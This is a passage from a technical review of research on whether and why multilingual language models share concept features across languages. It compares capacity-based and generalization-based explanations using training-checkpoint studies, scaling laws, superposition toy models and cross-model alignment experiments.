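Their multilinguality score averages the results of two tests, each run at the input (layer 0) and at layer 8. For *sentence retrieval*, they averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sentence and checked whether the closest sentence in the other language was its counterpart. For *word translation*, they did the same with single tokens. "Closest" means the smallest angle between vectors, so representations that would match only after being aligned can score poorly. The tests don't show which features the vectors contain.

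| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence retrieval, layer 0 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Sentence retrieval, layer 8 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Word translation, layer 0 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Word translation, layer 8 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| **Multilinguality score** | **0.70** | **0.58** |
| Score with separate position embeddings | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Score with all three links removed | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The last two rows come from models in which Dufter and Schütze removed links between the languages. The first link is the position embeddings, vectors that encode where a token stands in the sentence, which all languages normally share. The second is a set of special tokens, such as the one used to hide a word. The third comes from BERT's training, which replaces some words with random tokens that may come from the other language.

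The large model shared less, as the capacity explanation predicts, though this is the opposite of what Anthropic found. The drop from 0.70 to 0.58 is weak evidence by itself, because it comes entirely from word translation, for which the models had to process isolated words after training on sentences. Sentence retrieval did not get worse. At layer 8 the large model matched 97% of sentences with their counterparts, although it presumably had room to keep the languages apart, so scarce capacity is evidently not necessary for this kind of sharing.

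The result with separate position embeddings is better evidence. Without shared position embeddings to link the languages, the small model still matched some of the words and sentences, while the large one matched almost none. A model with spare capacity seems able to share features when the languages come with an obvious connection, but is under little pressure to find one by itself.

Limited capacity isn't *sufficient* for sharing either. When Dufter and Schütze reversed the word order of every sentence in the clone, the small model's score fell to 0.01, even though its capacity was just as limited and it predicted held-out text about as well, with a perplexity of 209 compared with 217. The two languages still had the same words in the same combinations, so a shared representation would have saved just as much capacity. The model didn't find one, so the fourth premise failed. Dufter and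 Schütze suspect this happened because the first word in English corresponded to the last word in the clone, whose position depends on the length of the sentence.

Parallel text also mattered. When the researchers trained the small model on one half of the New Testament in English and the other half in the clone, its score was only 0.25. Each language then had half as much text, and although the researchers trained for twice as many passes to compensate, the models still predicted held-out text worse than before. The lack of parallel sentences may therefore not be the only reason for the drop.

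Even the comparison between the two sizes is confounded. Dufter and Schütze trained the large model with a learning rate 20 times lower, so each update changed its weights less. The large model also overfitted. Its perplexity was lower than the small model's on the training text (2 against 9) but higher on held-out text (261 against 217). In both models, multilinguality rose late in training, when predictions of the training text were barely improving. In the small model it rose while predictions of held-out text were still improving, but in the large model it rose mostly after they had started to get worse.

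Dufter and Schütze take this as a sign that the small model had to use its parameters efficiently sooner. But the lower learning rate could also have delayed the large model. The large model did eventually align its languages, and a shortage of parameters seems unlikely to be the reason, since it had so little text to memorize.

The researchers repeated some of the experiments on Wikipedia text in English, German and Hindi. They finetuned a model in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it in the other two languages. Removing all three links lowered accuracy from 57% to 37% in German and from 45% to 38% in Hindi, where guessing would score about 33%. They used only the large design, because the small one performed poorly on this much text. The experiments on natural languages therefore give some support for the role of the links, but they don't test the effect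 of size.

Changes that have little to do with capacity can affect the score just as much. In *The Impact of Positional Encodings on Multilingual Compression*, Ravishankar and Søgaard (2021) used the same test to compare six ways of representing position in small models of a single width. They trained the models on English Wikipedia text and clones whose word order imitated that of other languages. The best method scored 69 out of 100 and the worst 48, even though the worst predicted English text better. This 21-point gap is larger than the 12-point gap between Dufter and Schütze's two model sizes, though the texts were different. Whether a model learns a shared representation seems to depend at least as much on how easily its design lets it match the languages as on how strongly limited capacity forces it to save parameters.

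### Do concepts merge during training?

More recent work has instead followed one model through its training. If a model first learns each language separately and then runs short of capacity, its separate representations should gradually merge.

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) looked for this in BLOOM, a family of multilingual models from 2022 whose developers released checkpoints, or copies saved during training. Their most detailed analysis was of the model with 560 million parameters. They chose 200 concepts, such as *earthquake* and *joy*, collected sentences with and without each concept, and translated them into the other languages. They then measured how well each neuron's activation predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. For each concept and language, they listed the 500 most predictive neurons, then counted how many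 neurons two languages' lists had in common.

The lists overlapped more as training progressed, especially in the middle layers. By the end, a typical pair of languages shared about 83 of their top 500 neurons, an overlap score of 83/917 = 0.09. The model has something like 100,000 neurons of this kind, so two random lists of 500 would share only two or three. Single neurons tend to respond to several things, so the overlap is at best a rough guide to how many *features* the languages share.

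Another experiment tested how the neurons affect the model's output. It set the 500 neurons for a concept to their typical values when the concept is present, then let the model write without a prompt. At step 10,000 of training, neurons chosen from Spanish sentences about earthquakes led mostly to Spanish text about earthquakes. At step 400,000, neurons chosen from Spanish sentences led mostly to English text, generally still about the right concept.

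This is fairly good evidence that the neurons came to represent the concept more than the language. But the model may have written in English because, with no prompt to set the language, it fell back on its most common one. English was the most common language in BLOOM's training text, followed by Chinese. Neurons chosen from Swahili sentences never produced a notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint. So the test is weaker evidence about whether the model can use the shared neurons to write in each language, which Riemenschneider and Frank also leave open.

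Their argument for the capacity explanation is weaker than their evidence for sharing. They start from the theory that limited capacity forces a model to share, and conclude that their results are consistent with compression. But "compression" can describe either the result or its cause. Shared neurons are by definition a more compact representation, so finding more of them shows that the representation became more compact, but not that limited capacity caused it. The same curve would appear if shared neurons improved predictions, or if the model just needed more training to learn which words correspond.

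Showing that limited capacity causes the merging would require varying capacity. Riemenschneider and Frank also study a larger model, BLOOM-7B1, with more than ten times as many parameters. If limited capacity drove the merging, the larger model should presumably merge its concepts later or less completely. They report the same trends in both models, but as a replication and not as a test of capacity. They even describe the overlap in the smaller model as substantial "despite the model's vast capacity", which seems at odds with the idea that it shares features because it is short of capacity.

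The timing within BLOOM doesn't clearly support their account either. Alignment rose strongly between steps 1,000 and 100,000, then hardly changed up to step 400,000. The model presumably kept learning after step 100,000, so one might expect the pressure on its capacity to keep rising. It may already have merged everything it could merge easily, but in that case the timing of the merging provides little evidence about its cause.

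### Early or late?

In a newer study, *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) found shared concepts near the start of training. They examined 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, and used activation patching to test for a causal effect.

In one example, the model must translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers take the activations for "mill" from prompts in other languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, average them, and insert them in place of the activations for "skirt". If the model then writes *moulin*, the French word for "mill", the averaged activations must carry the concept in a form the model can use to produce French, although none of them came from a prompt that included French. The researchers did this for 256 pairs of nouns, with English, Russian and Chinese as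 the output languages in the main experiments. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched.

For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted concept about as accurately as it translated the same word normally, or more accurately, across the checkpoints, including early ones. For comparison, the team also inserted activations from prompts that only required copying an English word. Half of EuroLLM's training text was English for most of its training, so if the model had first built concepts for English alone, these activations should have worked much better at the start than the averages from other languages. They did work best at first when the output was English, but the averages were not far behind. With Russian or Chinese output, the English activations did no better than the averages, and sometimes worse. Körner and colleagues conclude that language-specific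 concept spaces "do not strongly precede" shared ones.

This seems to contradict the Spanish phase that Riemenschneider and Frank found, but the two results may be compatible, partly because "early" means different things in the two studies. BLOOM's step 10,000 is 2.5% of the way to step 400,000. EuroLLM was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so if its 26 checkpoints are evenly spaced, they are about 150 billion tokens apart, or nearly 4% of training. A brief language-specific phase could be over before the first checkpoint. BLOOM has even fewer checkpoints, so the timing of its change is also imprecise. Riemenschneider and Frank also trained a small model with much more frequent checkpoints, on equal amounts of text in 16 languages. By step 512 of about 131,000, languages in the same family had already begun to align with one another. So some sharing can start very early even in models where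 it keeps increasing.

The studies also measure different things. Patching replaces a whole activation, so it can succeed if enough of the concept is shared, even when the languages also have many separate features. The neuron lists measure how much of the representation two languages share. A model could have a usable shared concept of a mill early in training and keep replacing language-specific neurons with shared ones long afterwards. Körner and colleagues find that the shared concepts improve during training and work less well for rare words.

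Training text may explain some of the difference too. EuroLLM's developers included translated texts throughout training, which give the model direct evidence of which words correspond. Dufter and Schütze's results suggest that parallel text can matter a great deal, even when the matching sentences aren't marked as pairs. In the last tenth of EuroLLM's training, the developers added translations between languages other than English and increased the share of high-quality text. Translation then improved, particularly for languages with less training text, such as Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues attribute this to the new translations, though the increase in high-quality text could have contributed. Their experiments on Apertus 8B and OLMo-2 7B suggest that the pattern isn't peculiar to EuroLLM, but they tested only the translation of single nouns.

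Early sharing is some evidence against the version of the capacity explanation in which a model first memorizes each language and compresses only once it is full. If EuroLLM already had usable shared concepts at its first checkpoints, it probably didn't have to run out of room to form them. The translated text, or some benefit to prediction, seems a more natural reason. But a model might be short of capacity from the beginning, because everything it learns competes for the same weights, and then even early sharing could be a way to save space. To test this second version, researchers would have to train models that differ only in capacity and compare how much they share at the same point in training. Dufter and Schütze came closest to this, but they also changed the learning rate.

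## If scarce capacity causes sharing, why would larger models share more?

A larger model has more room for separate copies of a feature in each language. If scarce capacity were the only reason for sharing, languages should share fewer features as models grow, provided the models have the same things to learn. Dufter and Schütze's two BERT models roughly fit this prediction, with the larger one sharing less. But the simple capacity explanation seems to predict the wrong direction for other models. Anthropic reported more sharing in the larger of its own two models, and the larger PREALIGN models also transferred facts between languages more easily.

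There are at least three ways to repair the scarcity explanation. Perhaps larger models also have more to learn, so they are just as short of room as small ones. Perhaps small models cannot build features abstract enough for several languages to share. Or perhaps training favours short descriptions even when the model has room for long ones, in which case sharing wouldn't depend on actual scarcity.

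### Extra width makes separate copies cheaper

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks to compress many features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. When the layer stores nearly all the features, the interference between them (the squared overlap of their directions) is inversely proportional to the layer's width. Four families of open language models matched the toy model's predictions.

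Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found that such a network behaves differently on either side of a critical width. Below it, the network gives directions to only some features and drops the rest, mostly the rare ones. Well above it, the network represents every feature, and the total error from interference is roughly

error ≈ (2σ²k² / w) · ln(m/k)

Here w is the width, m the number of features and k the number active at once, as in the earlier formulas, and σ² is the variance of an active feature's strength. (Their own formula gives the average per feature, which is this total divided by m.)

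In the earlier example of 10,000 concepts in five languages, with 50 active at once, separate copies for each language raise m to 50,000 and leave k unchanged. They therefore multiply the error by ln 1,000 / ln 200 ≈ 1.30 at any such width. But the error shrinks as the layer widens. If the variance is 1/3, as in the toy model, and a network that ignores every feature has an error of 100%, the copies add about 2 percentage points at a width of 2,048 and 1 point at 4,096. Each doubling of the width halves the error the model avoids by sharing.

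The pressure to share is probably strongest in networks below the critical width. These networks drop rare features first, and a Swahili copy of a concept is active much less often than one feature that serves five languages. A network could therefore keep the shared feature where it would drop the separate copies. So in the toy model, too, the *smallest* networks seem to benefit most from sharing.

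These toy models contain no languages, and their features cannot merge. They also leave out computation, and separate copies of a feature add far more to the weights required than to the width required. But larger models have more weights too, so scarcity still doesn't explain why they would share more, unless those weights also have more uses.

### Do larger models have more to learn?

Developers usually train larger models on more text. If the amount to learn grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a large model can be as short of capacity as a small one, which would explain why it shares as much. To explain why it shares more, the amount to learn has to grow faster than the model's capacity.

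The number of training tokens per parameter is a rough measure of crowding. Anthropic has not published token or parameter counts for its two models, so we cannot check the most important comparison. The PREALIGN models do allow a check. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) and *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also report both counts, but neither study measured sharing.

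| Models | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (PREALIGN) | 150 million, 400 million, 1.3 billion | 10.4 billion each | 69, 26, 8 |
| Foroutan and colleagues | 1.1 billion, 3 billion | 100 billion each | 91, 33 |
| Dag and colleagues (models without experts) | 93, 190, 349 and 590 million | 8, 16, 32 and 32 billion | 86, 84, 92, 54 |

In all three studies, the largest model had the fewest tokens per parameter. PREALIGN's results count against the scarce-capacity explanation even when scarcity is measured this way, because its largest model was the least crowded but transferred the most facts across languages.

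The largest PREALIGN model predicted text better than the smaller ones, so it may have learned more from each token and had more to store than the token count suggests. But to be as crowded as the smallest model, it would have to learn almost nine times as much from the same text, which seems unlikely.

A better reply is that none of these models was very short of capacity. EuroLLM-1.7B, a model built for actual use, was trained on about 2,350 tokens per parameter. Perhaps capacity only becomes scarce enough to matter in that range. If so, something else must explain the improvement with size in PREALIGN. Researchers could settle the matter by training models of several sizes on the same large body of text and counting the shared features. If sharing still rose with size, growing demand for capacity could not be the reason.

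### What adding languages costs

The usual evidence that capacity is scarce is that adding languages to a model of fixed size often worsens its performance in the existing ones. Researchers call this the *curse of multilinguality*.

*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes this effect in older models. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved performance, especially for languages with little text. But by 100 languages, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another had dropped from 71.8% to 67.7%. When the team widened the model as they added languages, it did as well with 30 languages as with 7, but still did worse with 100. They attribute that shortfall to the vocabulary, which they had kept at 150,000 entries for all the languages together.

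Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, controlled for this by giving the language under test its own tokenizer. Their models are also old and tiny, with at most 45 million parameters. In the largest models, adding a billion tokens of other languages harmed a language with plenty of text as much as removing 63% of its own text. In the smallest models, the harm was equivalent to removing 88%. Languages with very little text benefited instead, by the equivalent of up to 33% more text in the largest models and up to 12% in the smallest.

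More recent results are mixed. Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, compared models with human judgments of how related two uses of an ambiguous word are, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Multilingual models matched the judgments less well than English-only or Spanish-only models, even after accounting for model size. But the study tested only four multilingual models, all from older families such as BERT. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) reports the curse in models that read text as images, so a shortage of vocabulary entries cannot fully explain it. Adding languages lowered performance in the original four languages even with text and compute per language fixed, and using a larger model more than made up for the loss.

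Foroutan and colleagues, however, found that adding languages barely harmed English performance in models with 3 billion parameters. English always supplied 40 billion of the 100 billion training tokens, and the loss on English (a measure of prediction error) was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. But the languages appeared in their natural proportions, so most of the added ones contributed very little text. When sampling favoured rarer languages, the loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, still a small increase. The amount of text a model has to learn from the added languages probably matters more than the number of languages.

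The most useful estimate comes from a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts loss from the size of the model and its training text. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters. For a model with n languages, P parameters and D training tokens per language, their law is

loss = L₀ + A · n^φ / P^α + B · n^ψ / D^β

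where L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its text, and the other letters are fitted constants. They found φ = 0.11, so additional languages make the shortage of parameters somewhat worse, and ψ = −0.04, so they slightly reduce the text that each language needs. To serve four times as many languages without making any of them worse, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text in total, which is 32% less text per language.

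If a model instead divided its parameters equally among n separate languages, each language would have P/n parameters and the middle term would be A · n^α / P^α. Four times as many languages would then need four times as many parameters. The figure of 1.4 implies that α is about 0.45, so φ is about a quarter of its value under complete separation. This is decent evidence that multilingual models aren't collections of separate single-language models. But the languages could be sharing general machinery, such as the ability to copy a name from earlier in the text, rather than features for concepts.

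Under the same law, growing demand looks less promising as a way to rescue the scarcity explanation. If merging the copies of one concept frees a fixed number of parameters, the benefit depends on how steeply the middle term falls as P grows, which is proportional to 1/P^(1+α). A model ten times as large then gains about 1/28 as much from each merger. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the benefit by only 16%, and adding more text per language doesn't raise it at all, because D appears only in the last term. The lack of any effect from more text is partly an artefact of the formula. When Dag and colleagues let the number of parameters affect the last term as well, and made another change, the formula predicted new models better.

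### Doing worse is not the same as sharing less

Longpre and colleagues found that the penalty for adding languages shrinks in larger models, as Chang and colleagues had found for languages with plenty of text. The penalty would shrink even if the languages shared nothing, because each language would have more parameters of its own, so these findings don't by themselves show that larger models share more. In the completely separate model, going from one language to n raises the loss by A(n^α − 1)/P^α, and multiplying the parameters by ten divides this increase by 10^0.45, or about 2.8.

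The study by Dag and colleagues shows that the penalty is weak evidence of how much languages share. They used *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, or experts, and sends each token through only one of them. This adds parameters with hardly any extra computation per token. With 32 experts, the penalty for going from 12 to 200 languages was 83% smaller than in an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters and the same text per language. The languages may have used separate experts and stopped competing, in which case they shared less, or they may have used the additional experts together.

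Answering this requires looking inside the model. Dag and colleagues cite a 2026 study of mixture-of-experts models by Bandarkar and colleagues, in which experts specialized by language in the early and late layers but handled many languages in the middle ones. This counts against the simple capacity explanation, because these models have plenty of room for separate experts in the middle layers too. Still, one expert could hold separate features for each language it handles.

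More sharing might even make performance worse. When Chang and colleagues added other languages to the training data for a language that already had plenty of text, similar languages hurt performance slightly more than dissimilar ones. Similar languages presumably share more features, so more sharing may well have accompanied worse performance there.

A crowded model can also perform badly for reasons that have little to do with which features it shares. Trott and Rivière found that multilingual models cut words into more pieces, spread their representations over a narrower range of directions and, in Spanish, paid less attention to the word that settles the meaning. Once they accounted for these three measures, knowing that a model was multilingual no longer helped predict its performance. The cause is still uncertain because their analysis is correlational and one correlation went in the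 opposite direction from what would be expected, with more attention accompanying worse performance.

### Are small models unable to build shared features?

A small model might have the most to gain from sharing features and still fail to share them. The concept of largeness is further from the text than the spelling of *large* or *grand*, and a model may need several layers to compute it. If small models learn only features close to the text, sharing would appear only once a model is deep or large enough to compute more abstract ones.

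The best evidence for this comes from *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K, Wang and colleagues, 2019). It trained BERT models on Russian and a clone of English with every character replaced. It then finetuned the models on the clone to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them in both languages. The last column below gives the proportion of the accuracy above chance (33.3%) that carried over to Russian.

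| Layers | Parameters | Cloned English | Russian | Gap | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 million | 66.6% | 45.0% | 21.6 | 35% |
| 6 | 139 million | 78.3% | 63.1% | 15.2 | 66% |
| 24 | 139 million | 78.9% | 67.6% | 11.3 | 75% |
| 12 | 4 million | 65.5% | 46.6% | 18.9 | 41% |
| 12 | 30 million | 76.6% | 61.4% | 15.2 | 65% |
| 12 | 133 million | 79.0% | 65.7% | 13.3 | 71% |
| 12 | 283 million | 79.6% | 65.4% | 14.2 | 69% |

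Depth affected transfer more than the number of parameters did. K and colleagues kept the number of parameters roughly constant by making the shallower models wider, and the one-layer model transferred worst even though it was the widest. A 12-layer model with about 3% as many parameters as the one-layer model did slightly better in Russian. At 12 layers, adding parameters helped a good deal up to what looks like a threshold of about 30 million, and little after that.

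However, the team tested only transfer and didn't check which features the languages shared. The threshold also probably doesn't explain Anthropic's result. If the smaller of Anthropic's two models was the 18-layer research model, it was already deeper than the 12-layer BERT models that transferred fairly well.

PREALIGN is evidence against the stronger version of this explanation, that small models cannot hold shared features, because even its smallest model transferred many facts across languages once it had help. A weaker version could still be true, in which depth and spare capacity make shared features easier to find.

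How sharing changes above the threshold depends on why models share. If they share to save scarce capacity, sharing should rise at first and then fall as models gain capacity. The levelling-off in *LiveCLKTBench* and the near-tie between the two Qwen models are compatible with a plateau, but neither shows a clear decline. If sharing instead kept rising steadily in models far above any plausible threshold, this defence of the scarcity explanation would fail.

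### A preference for short descriptions

A model can also favour sharing when it has room for separate copies. One possible mechanism is *weight decay*, a common training setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Suppose the penalty for the weights that compute one concept is c. Five separate copies have a total penalty of 5c and one shared copy has a penalty of c, so sharing reduces the penalty by 4c whatever the model's width. The benefit from reduced interference, however, shrinks as width increases.

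Liu and colleagues found that, with the same width and data, a toy network trained with strong weight decay represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, while one trained with weak decay represented nearly all the features in the data. So a network's width alone doesn't determine how many features it represents.

This is not yet evidence that weight decay makes languages share features. The toy network saved weights by dropping rare features, and it had no duplicates to merge. The networks that saved more weights also had higher losses. A direct test would train multilingual models that differ only in weight decay and count their shared features. If stronger decay made no difference, the weight decay explanation would be wrong. The general claim would still be hard to refute, because a defender could point to some other preference for simplicity in training.

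A constant saving also doesn't explain why sharing would *increase* with size. Larger models would have to be better at finding the short description. This is plausible, given that the small PREALIGN model needed help to find a shared representation. But training can fail to find a short description, as it did when Dufter and Schütze reversed the clone's word order.

### Which repair differs from the generalization explanation?

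The threshold concerns whether a model can build shared features, so it is compatible with every explanation of sharing. A model that can build them could do so because they save capacity or because they improve its predictions.

The simplicity explanation is hard to separate from the generalization explanation, because a shorter description of the training text often also predicts new text better. The two imply different results only when every language has so much text of its own that sharing no longer improves predictions. A preference for simplicity should still produce shared features then, but the generalization explanation gives no reason to expect them.

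The growing-demand explanation leads to the most distinct prediction. If researchers keep a model's size fixed and give each language more text, the model has more to learn in the same space, so it should share more. Under the generalization explanation, it should have less reason to share, since a language with plenty of text has less to gain from the others. Chang and colleagues did find that the benefit of adding other languages disappeared as a language's own text increased, but they measured performance, which could have fallen whether or not the languages shared more features. The PREALIGN results are more direct evidence against growing demand, though they come from a test of facts in models trained on few tokens per parameter.

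## Do shared features arise because they generalize across languages?

The same concept appears far more often in training data for some languages than for others. According to the generalization explanation, a feature shared by several languages is trained on examples from all of them, so each language needs fewer examples of its own. Sharing can therefore improve prediction whether or not the model is short of capacity.

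### What a rare concept gains

Suppose a model's training text mentions quicksand 20 times in Icelandic and 2,000 times in English. If the model uses a separate feature for each language, it has only 20 examples to learn how Icelandic text about quicksand tends to continue, whereas a shared feature lets it learn from all 2,020. It still has to learn from the Icelandic text that *kviksyndi* means quicksand, but that is much less than learning everything about quicksand.

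To see how large the gain could be, suppose learning the feature means estimating one number, such as how much quicksand should raise the probability of the word "sink". If each example gives a noisy reading of that number with variance σ², the average of n readings has an expected squared error of σ²/n. Sharing then makes the error 101 times smaller in Icelandic and about 1% smaller in English.

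This assumes that the right number is the same in both languages. If it differs by δ, the pooled average is slightly wrong for English and quite wrong for Icelandic. With n₁ examples in one language and n₂ in the other, sharing reduces the expected error only if

δ² < σ² (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

and this condition turns out to be the same for both languages. With 20 and 2,000 examples, δ can be as large as 0.22σ. With 2,000 in each, it can be only 0.03σ. Languages that both have plenty of text therefore gain from sharing only where their concepts match almost exactly, unless the model combines a shared feature with small corrections for each language.

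Each training step adjusts the weights only to make the current text more probable, regardless of any later benefit from sharing features. But each English sentence about quicksand improves a shared feature that the model can also use on the next Icelandic sentence about it, and leaves a purely Icelandic feature unchanged. The shared feature should therefore become useful sooner than the Icelandic feature, and the model should come to rely on it. This works only once the shared feature is at least slightly active in both languages, so something else must start the process.

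Li and colleagues measured the gain in a model with 150 million parameters. They tested the easiest possible case, a cloned language whose concepts match those of English exactly.

| Training text | Perplexity on the clone |
|---|---|
| 100 million tokens of the clone | 47.2 |
| The same, plus 10 billion tokens of English | 21.6 |
| The same, plus help with matching the words | 16.5 |
| 10 billion tokens of the clone | 16.2 |

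Adding English text closed 73% of the gap in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) between training on 100 million and 10 billion tokens of the clone. Also helping the model match the words closed 98% of it. That help lowered perplexity by 24% in the clone but only about 9% in Chinese and German, real languages whose grammars differ from English and whose concepts match it less exactly.

Wu (2022), in *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?*, found that models do better on languages with little text when they also train on other languages. For four such languages, BERT models trained on one language alone did worse in most cases than multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

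Better prediction doesn't prove that the languages share concepts, though. Without help, the model in the clone experiment did hardly better than guessing when tested in the clone on facts it had learned in English. Yet it had already closed most of the gap in prediction, and it judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well in the clone (74.9%) as in English (79.8%). So it probably gained mainly from general mechanisms, such as those for grammar, rather than from features for particular facts.

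The timing of the word matching gives some support to the idea of pooled examples. Perplexity on the clone fell to 17.1 when Li and colleagues matched the words only before the main training, but only to 19.7 when they matched them afterwards. This is what one would expect if the features have to be shared while the model learns from the English examples. But matching the words throughout training didn't help at all (22.1), which pooling doesn't predict. Li and colleagues suspect that too much training on word pairs harmed the model's general language ability.

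### Why a larger model might gain more

Pooling across languages matters most for rare concepts, and larger models probably represent more of them. In the toy networks of Guo, Liu and Gore, layers that were too narrow dropped the rare features first. If language models do the same, the features that a larger model adds are mostly rare ones, so the *proportion* of shared features could rise with size. Some rare concepts, such as the names of Icelandic farms, would instead lower the proportion because other languages hardly ever mention them.

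A larger model may also find matches across languages more easily. Without a translation, a model can learn that *kviksyndi* means quicksand only by detecting that the two words occur in similar situations. A model that represents situations in more detail should do this more reliably.

However, larger models also tend to learn more from each example, so a large model might build a decent Icelandic feature from 20 sentences and depend less on the English ones. Results from Chang and colleagues suggest that, on balance, larger models still gain more from other languages, since languages with very little text benefited more in the larger models they tested. But that study measured performance rather than features.

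### Do separately trained models find the same concepts?

Pooling helps only if the languages need roughly the same features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they should. It claims that capable models converge on similar representations, even when one learns from images and another from text, because all the data reflect the same world.

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer representations to choose from, because few work for all of them. A larger model is more likely to find the best of these. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger networks. Huh and colleagues therefore expect representations to converge when models have plenty of capacity, whereas under the capacity explanation, models share features because they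 have too little.

If the hypothesis holds for languages, an English model and a German model should develop similar representations even when trained separately. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* using the Goldfish models, each of which is trained on a single language. The main experiments covered nine languages, with models that had the same design and 125 million parameters each but shared no weights, vocabulary or training text.

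The team gave each pair of models the same sentences in their two languages and computed CKA between the resulting activations. For comparison, they shuffled the sentences of one language so that the pairs were no longer translations. At the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled pairs. Shuffling changes neither the models nor the sentences, so the difference must come from what the paired sentences have in common. Scores were lower for single words than for whole sentences, but the gap was still clear (0.38 against 0.03).

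English text in the other training sets probably doesn't explain this. In samples of the training text for the other eight languages, the team confidently identified at most 0.1% of lines as English. That is about 1 MB of the 1,000 MB each model saw, less than the smallest training set in the study.

Alignment, measured by CKA, also grew with the amount of training text, rising at every step from 5 MB to 10, 100 and 1,000 MB. The step from 10 to 100 MB also changes model size, because the models trained on 5 and 10 MB have 39 million parameters and those trained on 100 and 1,000 MB have 125 million. Model size stays fixed in the other two steps, which show that more text is enough to strengthen alignment.

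Zhou and colleagues also report that alignment strengthens with model size, but none of their experiments varies size alone. They tested five models of roughly a billion parameters from different research groups, in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. Their alignment averaged 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled pairs, so they were no more alike than the small Goldfish models. The five models also differ in design and training text, which could hide an effect of size.

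Related languages aligned better, with a CKA of 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. (The reported values aren't entirely consistent, with English–French at 0.81 in one place and 0.86 in another, but these differences are small compared with the gap between real and shuffled pairs.) Syntactic distance, a measure of how much two grammars differ, was the best of the predictors tested. Its rank correlation with CKA was −0.64, where −1 would mean that alignment always fell as distance rose. CKA also had a correlation of −0.43 with the models' average loss, so models that had learned their languages better were more alike.

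The effect of grammar doesn't fit well with the idea that models converge simply because they describe the same world, since Arabic text describes that world too. Some of the effect might come from the measurement, because the team gave later words in a sentence more weight, and languages with similar word order tend to put the same words last. The 36 language pairs also come from only nine languages, and syntactic distance correlates with language family and geography, so it is hard to tell which of these matters.

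Zhou and colleagues summarize criticisms of CKA. Davari and colleagues (2023) found that a few directions with high variance can dominate the score. According to Gröger and colleagues (2026), greater width and depth inflate such scores. This is a particular problem for claims that larger models are more alike. After correcting for chance, Gröger and colleagues found that only agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. But Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that scores based on neighbours, which Huh and colleagues used, can depend on the scale of the evaluation. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested whether one model can use another's representations.

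### Moving a fact from one model to another

They first looked for a rotation that turns one model's activations into the other's. If row i of X is the English model's vector for a sentence and row i of Y is the German model's vector for its translation, the best rotation W is the one that minimizes

‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

The condition allows W to rotate or mirror the whole set of vectors but not to stretch it. The team fitted W on about 4,000 pairs of translations for each pair of languages, then tested it on about 1,000 new ones. Applying W raised the share of cases in which the closest vector in the other language belonged to the right translation from 0.2% to 88.7%. Maps that could also stretch the space brought vectors closer to their targets on average, but the closest vector was the right translation less often (81%).

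The patching experiment then tested whether a rotated vector from one model works inside the other. For example, the German model reads a prompt asking for the capital of Spain. The researchers rotate the English model's activations for "France" and use them to replace the German model's activations at the word for Spain, from some layer onwards. The patch counts as a success if the German model then gives "Paris" a higher probability than before.

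Patching in the rotated English activations worked for 66 to 85% of the pairs of countries, depending on which of five languages received the patch. Patching with the receiving model's own activations for France worked for 76 to 98%, which sets a rough ceiling. Random vectors with similar statistics worked about half the time, and English activations without the rotation worked less than half the time. The team had fitted the rotation on whole sentences from other texts, so its success on single country names is fairly strong evidence that the models' representations correspond in a way that affects what the models do.

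The result is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract says the patch flips the prediction "in most cases", but a patch counts as successful if it makes Paris more likely, even if Paris doesn't become the model's answer. A patch that made every capital more likely would also count. Zhou and colleagues rejected one of the stretching maps partly because it tended to raise the probability of both capitals. They also chose the starting layer for patching separately for each language, to get good results. With a fixed layer, the success rate for German was 80% rather than 85%. Across six other kinds of facts, such as the author of a book, the success rate ranged from 47 to 79%. It was higher than for random vectors in all six, but convincingly so in only three.

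The rotation also leaves much unexplained. When Zhou and colleagues mapped English onto French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the remaining error around the middle of the network was 79 to 93% as large as the target vectors. They consider this error mostly harmless because most of it lies in directions along which the target varies little. But a model in superposition may well store many rare features along such directions. The broad arrangement of meanings seems to be similar across the models, but it is less clear that they have matching features for concepts as specific as quicksand.

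### Similar geometry is not yet a shared feature

The rotation experiment shows how far alignable representations can be from shared ones. CKA between the models was 0.71 both before and after the rotation, but before the rotation, almost no sentence was closest to its own translation. The models' concepts were arranged similarly but along different directions.

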